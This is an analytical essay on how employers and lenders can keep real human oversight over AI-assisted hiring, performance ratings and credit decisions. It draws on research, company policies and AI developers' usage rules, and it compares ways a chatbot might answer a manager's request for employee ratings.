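Green would make an agency justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that any human oversight works. The public would then have to approve it. How much the algorithm may do would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs:

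| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or entirely algorithmic | Mostly or entirely human, with algorithms where research shows a benefit |
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or entirely human, with algorithms where research shows a benefit | Entirely human |

A well-tested credit scorecard probably belongs in the top left and a chatbot's rating of an employee in the bottom right.

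Green is too pessimistic about overrides. The suppliers who adjusted credit limits with a slider improved on a good model, and he himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff caught many of its errors. But he is right that an organisation relying on reviewers to catch mistakes should first have to show that they do. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, published before the EU adopted its AI Act, proposed randomised trials of human oversight for every high-risk use. Under the proposal, if reviewers couldn't correct a system's biases, nobody would be allowed to use it in that form.

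Green's proposal would need changes for a private employer, which has no voters to ask. Its board or a staff council could approve the tool instead, though a board that wants to save money isn't very independent.

### Recruiters who feel in control

People may not notice that they have lost control. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiters in the United States who use generative AI in their work. Most insisted that they made the decisions. "Bottom line, we don't use AI to make any, like, real decisions in hiring," one director of recruitment said.

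He also said that AI turns a conversation with the hiring manager into interview questions and a rubric for assessing candidates, and that his team didn't have to change much. Once, his staff used an AI-written rubric without checking it and found that its seventh item covered something they had never asked candidates about. Surati and colleagues call AI an "invisible architect" because it shapes the criteria and the evidence before anyone thinks a decision has begun.

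Another recruiter used an AI agent to screen applicants. She said she could "almost blindly" send the 15% it approved to interview, but still felt in control because she was responsible for it. Being responsible for the agent gives her a reason to check its choices, but it doesn't mean she has.

Many of the recruiters were pushed into using AI, some by employers that had made it a corporate goal and others by a flood of applications written with AI. One recruiter with about a year's experience worried that she might one day be unable to do her job without ChatGPT. If junior recruiters never learn to assess candidates unaided, they won't be able to supervise software that does it, however much authority and time they have.

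The study is small and included only people who already used generative AI. Surati and colleagues relied on what recruiters told them and didn't compare hiring decisions made with and without AI. So the interviews show how AI can influence a decision unnoticed, but not how many candidates got a different result because of it.

Removing the AI's score doesn't by itself produce a careful human decision. Some recruiters reacted to AI-polished applications by relying more on intuition. They spoke of "vibe checks" and of knowing who would fit the culture, which brings back the kind of judgement that scores were supposed to improve on.

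### AI that organises evidence but gives no score

According to Carrier Management, JPMorgan Chase lets managers use an internal chatbot to help write performance reviews, but they may not use AI to assign scores or to decide pay or promotions. Managers therefore have to decide on a score without seeing one from AI first.

JPMorgan's rule leaves managers to do most of the judging without the consistency a good score could have added. The loss is small where nobody can show that the score is accurate, as with most ratings of office work, but large for a lender with a tested scorecard. The rule is a policy, not an experiment, so it doesn't show whether managers rate people better without AI scores.

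The rule would most obviously fail if managers broke it. The bank can check its own chatbot, but not a personal account on a manager's phone. In a survey of 1,000 managers by the company Headway, 33% had already used AI to write feedback or prepare a review, according to TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review*. Some of them may only have wanted their grammar corrected, but others may have asked for a draft before forming any opinion about the employee.

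David Walton, an employment lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *How to Use AI for Annual Job Reviews While Reducing Bias Risks* (2025), advises employers to start with something a person has written and use AI to improve it. He warns against giving AI unsorted notes and asking it for a complete review, which is almost exactly what the manager with the five employees did.

### How a summary can contain a verdict

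Even if the manager asks only for a summary, the chatbot has to choose what to include. Suppose her notes on one employee have eight good entries and four bad ones. A four-entry summary could mention three of the bad entries and one of the good ones. Every sentence would be true, and she would probably rate him a 2. A different selection from the same notes could easily lead her to rate him a 4.

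Tone can have the same effect. "He missed the March deadline" and "he delivered in April, after the client changed the brief" may describe the same project. Chatbots also tend to flatter, and Carrier Management warns that reviews written with them may be too positive to address poor performance. The Business Times' *Go ahead, let AI write your performance review* similarly complains that language models make abysmal and outstanding work sound much alike. A manager who reads five pleasant summaries may give all five employees a 3.

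The original evidence is a safeguard only if somebody looks at it. One recruiter in Surati and colleagues' study gave hiring managers AI summaries of his interviews. Full transcripts were available, but he said it was very uncommon for anyone to review them. A hiring manager who chooses between candidates from summaries alone may not know what the software left out.

A manager can reduce the chatbot's influence on her ratings by asking it to organize her notes instead of summarizing them. It could sort every entry under the same headings for each employee, keeping the dates and her original wording, without adding adjectives or overall conclusions. The result would take longer to read than a summary. A large employer could also test its summaries by randomly assigning some managers to read the full notes on an employee and others to read only the summary. If the two groups gave different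 ratings on average, that would show that the summary was affecting the ratings.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An employer that wants AI ratings can have the manager enter her own first. She then has an opinion to compare with the AI's rating, and HR can see whether she changed her rating afterward and by how much. The HR system has to save her first rating before it shows her the AI's. Otherwise, she can skip the step by entering any number and correcting it later.

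Green cites this as one of the more promising designs. In an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), people followed wrong AI suggestions less often when they had to answer first, or wait for the suggestion, than when they were simply given it with an explanation. But they least liked the designs that helped them most, so staff may look for ways around them.

Asking people to judge first makes decisions worse when the AI is better than they are and they stick to their first answers. If a lender's score is accurate, for example, loan officers who judge first could wrongly override it more often. The method also fails if a manager enters a 3 for everyone to get to the next screen.

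Prompts that force reflection are meant to prevent this. The system might ask the manager for the strongest fact against her rating, or what the employee would have had to do to get one point more. Surati and colleagues suggest making recruiters explain a gut feeling before they see anything from the AI. Such prompts take a few minutes per person and should be more useful than a general warning to be careful, since Green cites evidence that automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to check. But the manager can paste the question into a chatbot and copy the answer, so HR can't assume that a thoughtful answer reflects her own thinking.

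The AI could also check her ratings without rating anyone itself. She would enter five ratings with a reason for each, and the AI would point out that she had counted a client's complaint against one employee but ignored a similar complaint about another. She would then have to decide whether the cases really differed. This check targets inconsistency, the main weakness of human judges in the studies that compared them with formulas. Those studies support the design only indirectly, so an employer would still have to test whether the flags improve ratings or just annoy people.

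False alarms could become a problem in larger teams. A team of five has ten pairs of employees to compare, but a team of 20 has 190. If the AI wrongly flagged 5% of those, the manager would get nine or ten pointless questions, and she might start to dismiss the good ones too. She could also pass the check by rewriting her reasons until they matched her ratings.

### Rubrics and several raters

A *structured rubric* lists what the rater must assess and describes what each score means. A 3 for customer support might mean that the employee met the agreed target and reopened few tickets. Research on interviews gives good reason to expect rubrics to help. In a 2022 review of hiring studies, Sackett and colleagues estimated that the correlation with later job performance was about 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones.

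Somebody has to write the rubric, and that takes more thought than buying software. Nora Jenkins Townson, who runs an external HR department for technology companies, told Carrier Management that start-ups often pitch her tools they claim have fixed performance reviews. She thinks such tools work well only if the company has already defined success for each job. A company that asks a chatbot for that definition may get a sensible one, or one that includes a criterion unrelated to the work.

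Adding raters makes the average rating more reliable, but only if they rate separately. If three managers discuss an employee first, the most senior one may in effect decide for all of them. If all three consult the same chatbot, their errors won't be independent either. With several raters, the employee may also have nobody to ask for an explanation, because each can say the others gave the low rating. So one of them should make the final decision and explain it.

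### Checking the reviewers

An employer that relies on people to catch a system's errors can plant some errors and count how many those people find. For example, it could add fake applications to a recruiter's queue that clearly meet the requirements but are marked red. Airport security does something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags.

Planted cases may also help reviewers stay alert. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only one in a hundred did. A recruiter who almost never finds a mistake is in much the same position as people searching for the rarer targets.

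The employer needs a fair number of cases to learn much. If the recruiter catches four out of 20, her estimated catch rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. The employer also has to write convincing fake applications and make sure that none of them takes a real applicant's interview. The method fails if recruiters learn to recognise the fakes. It works only for errors that everyone would agree on, such as an overlooked qualification, so it can't test how well a recruiter judges promise.

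Records can help keep people accountable for more of the decisions, but the usual kind may make things worse. If employees must give a reason only when they override the tool, a busy employee can save time by agreeing with it. Allegheny County, for example, requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval when staff override its child-welfare tool. Green lists this among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate.

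An employer can remove some of this incentive by also asking reviewers to explain a random sample of the decisions where they agree with the AI. If a team makes 1,000 decisions a month and spends three minutes explaining each agreement in a 5% sample, that adds about two and a half hours of work a month. Reviewers who don't know which cases they will have to explain have some reason to look at all of them. Their reasons may turn into stock phrases, so somebody has to read them and ask about any that would fit every applicant.

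### Appeals

An appeal brings in the person most likely to know about a mistake. The employee with the 2, for example, knows that the complaint was withdrawn. Sanders, in *Algorithmic Managers*, proposes that employers tell applicants when they plan to use AI, possibly with a right to request human review, and give them a reason if an algorithm rejects them. He takes the idea from the American law on consumer reports.

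But appeals leave most mistakes uncorrected if few people file them. Suppose a tool wrongly rejects 40 of 400 applicants and 5% of rejected applicants appeal. If people with good cases are no more likely to appeal than others, only about two of the 40 will. Green also objects that appeals put the work on the person already harmed, who may lack the knowledge or time to pursue one.

The person who hears the appeal must be able to reverse the decision and shouldn't start from the score. The manager's boss could read the notes and the employee's response, choose a rating, and only then look at the score of 2. She should also check whether the same mistake affected anyone else. If the chatbot had counted withdrawn complaints against three employees, correcting only the rating of the employee who appealed would reward him for appealing and leave the other two with the wrong ratings.

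### What AI developers require of their users

Developers of general-purpose chatbots have their own rules on these uses. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas, including employment and credit, "without human review". For ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for its users, OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies* similarly bars automated credit and employment decisions without human involvement.

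OpenAI's policy doesn't define human review, so the manager could argue that a glance at five numbers counts as review. She might have more difficulty with OpenAI's rule against evaluating or classifying people based on their social behaviour or personal traits. The wording leaves room for argument, but a rating for closed support tickets seems safe, and a rating for "attitude" might not be.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires someone to "meaningfully review" high-risk recommendations before anyone acts on them. The reviewer must have the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field and the authority to change it. The reviewer remains responsible for the decision, and the person it affects must be told clearly that AI played a part. The policy explicitly covers loan approvals and refusals, credit limits, and credit scores used for such decisions. An earlier *Usage policy update*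 listed employment-related uses among those needing extra safeguards, but limited the requirements to outputs that consumers see.

Anthropic's rule covers authority, knowledge and responsibility, and a review can hardly be meaningful unless the reviewer has time to do it. A loan officer who had Claude produce a credit score and passed it on without reading it would break the rule. But a developer that can see the request for a score usually can't see what the user does with the answer, so these rules depend heavily on users being honest.

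They also put the responsibility on the user, which could make her a moral crumple zone for the developer. There is a good case for holding her responsible, because the developer doesn't know the employee and didn't choose to use a chatbot for his review. But the developer knows, or could find out, how consistent its model's ratings are. If it advertises the model for performance reviews without disclosing this, the manager shouldn't take all the blame.

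### How an assistant could respond to a request for a rating

When the manager pastes in her notes and asks for ratings from 1 to 5, developers could train the assistant to respond in at least three ways.

When a manager asks a chatbot to rate an employee, the chatbot could refuse. It has no record of how such ratings turned out and may give a different number tomorrow, and only a refusal guarantees that its number won't become the employee's rating. But the manager may then use another chatbot or rate by instinct, which isn't obviously better for the employee. A refusal would also turn away a manager who has already rated her staff carefully and wants a second opinion.

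A second opinion from an AI might expose a manager's grudge or oversight, and the manager can decide what to do with it. But while the AI could give a rating with caveats, the HR system has a box for the number and none for the caveats. In the experiment with biased hiring recommendations, even people who called the advice poor often followed it. A range such as "2 to 4, depending on how much the complaint matters" would be harder to copy into the box and more honest than a single number.

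The assistant could instead organise her evidence against her own criteria. It would ask what a 3 means in her team, sort the notes under the criteria she gives, and point out gaps, such as the lack of any notes from before June. It might ask whether anyone had followed up the client's complaint. She would still choose the rating. This takes longer, and the assistant can still suggest a verdict through its selection of notes and its tone. If she has no criteria, she may accept the ones the assistant suggests.

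When a real bonus depends on the answer and the manager hasn't given a view, the best default is probably for the AI to organise the evidence. If she gives her own ratings and reasons first, the case for the AI giving a second opinion is much stronger. Refusing makes most sense when the user clearly intends to act on the ratings without reading them, for example when they ask for a program that fires everyone who gets a 1.

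### The manager, the high-volume employer and the lender

The manager with five employees can meet all four conditions with little effort. She could write down what each rating means, rate everyone from her own notes with a reason for each rating, and then use the chatbot to look for inconsistencies and missing evidence. Before submitting a rating of 2, she could show the employee the facts behind it, and would then learn about the withdrawn complaint. At 40 minutes per person, this takes three hours and 20 minutes. Her employer has to give her that time, and someone above her has to hear appeals. Planted cases and override statistics would be useless because five ratings are too few to show a pattern.

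The company with 10,000 applications for 100 places can't do this for every applicant. If it interviews 500 people, it rejects the other 9,500 based on a score, and having a recruiter click through those rejections would only give it someone to blame. It would be more honest to call the rejections automated, provide any safeguards the law requires, and make a senior person accountable for the rule that produces them. That person would choose the criterion and threshold, check the results for each group of applicants, and have the power to stop the company from using the tool. She would be accountable for how the company rejects people, but not for considering each applicant individually.

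She would also need evidence about the people she never sees. Recruiters could read a random 200 of the rejected applications without seeing the scores, which would take about 17 hours at five minutes each. If six of the applicants clearly met the published requirements for an interview, that would be 3%, or about 285 of the 9,500. The true number could plausibly be from about 100 to 600. Even the low end would justify looking for the cause. If the tool had misread one kind of qualification, the company could reconsider everyone who had it.

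A lender with a tested scorecard has the least need for a person to judge applicants first. Its head of credit risk can answer for the scorecard, using repayment records as evidence. A loan officer should answer for his overrides, which he would make only when he knows something the scorecard leaves out. It makes little sense for him to sign every refusal as if he had decided it. His time would be better spent on refused applicants who say that a missed payment on their file belongs to someone else, as long as he can correct the record, run the score again and approve the loan.
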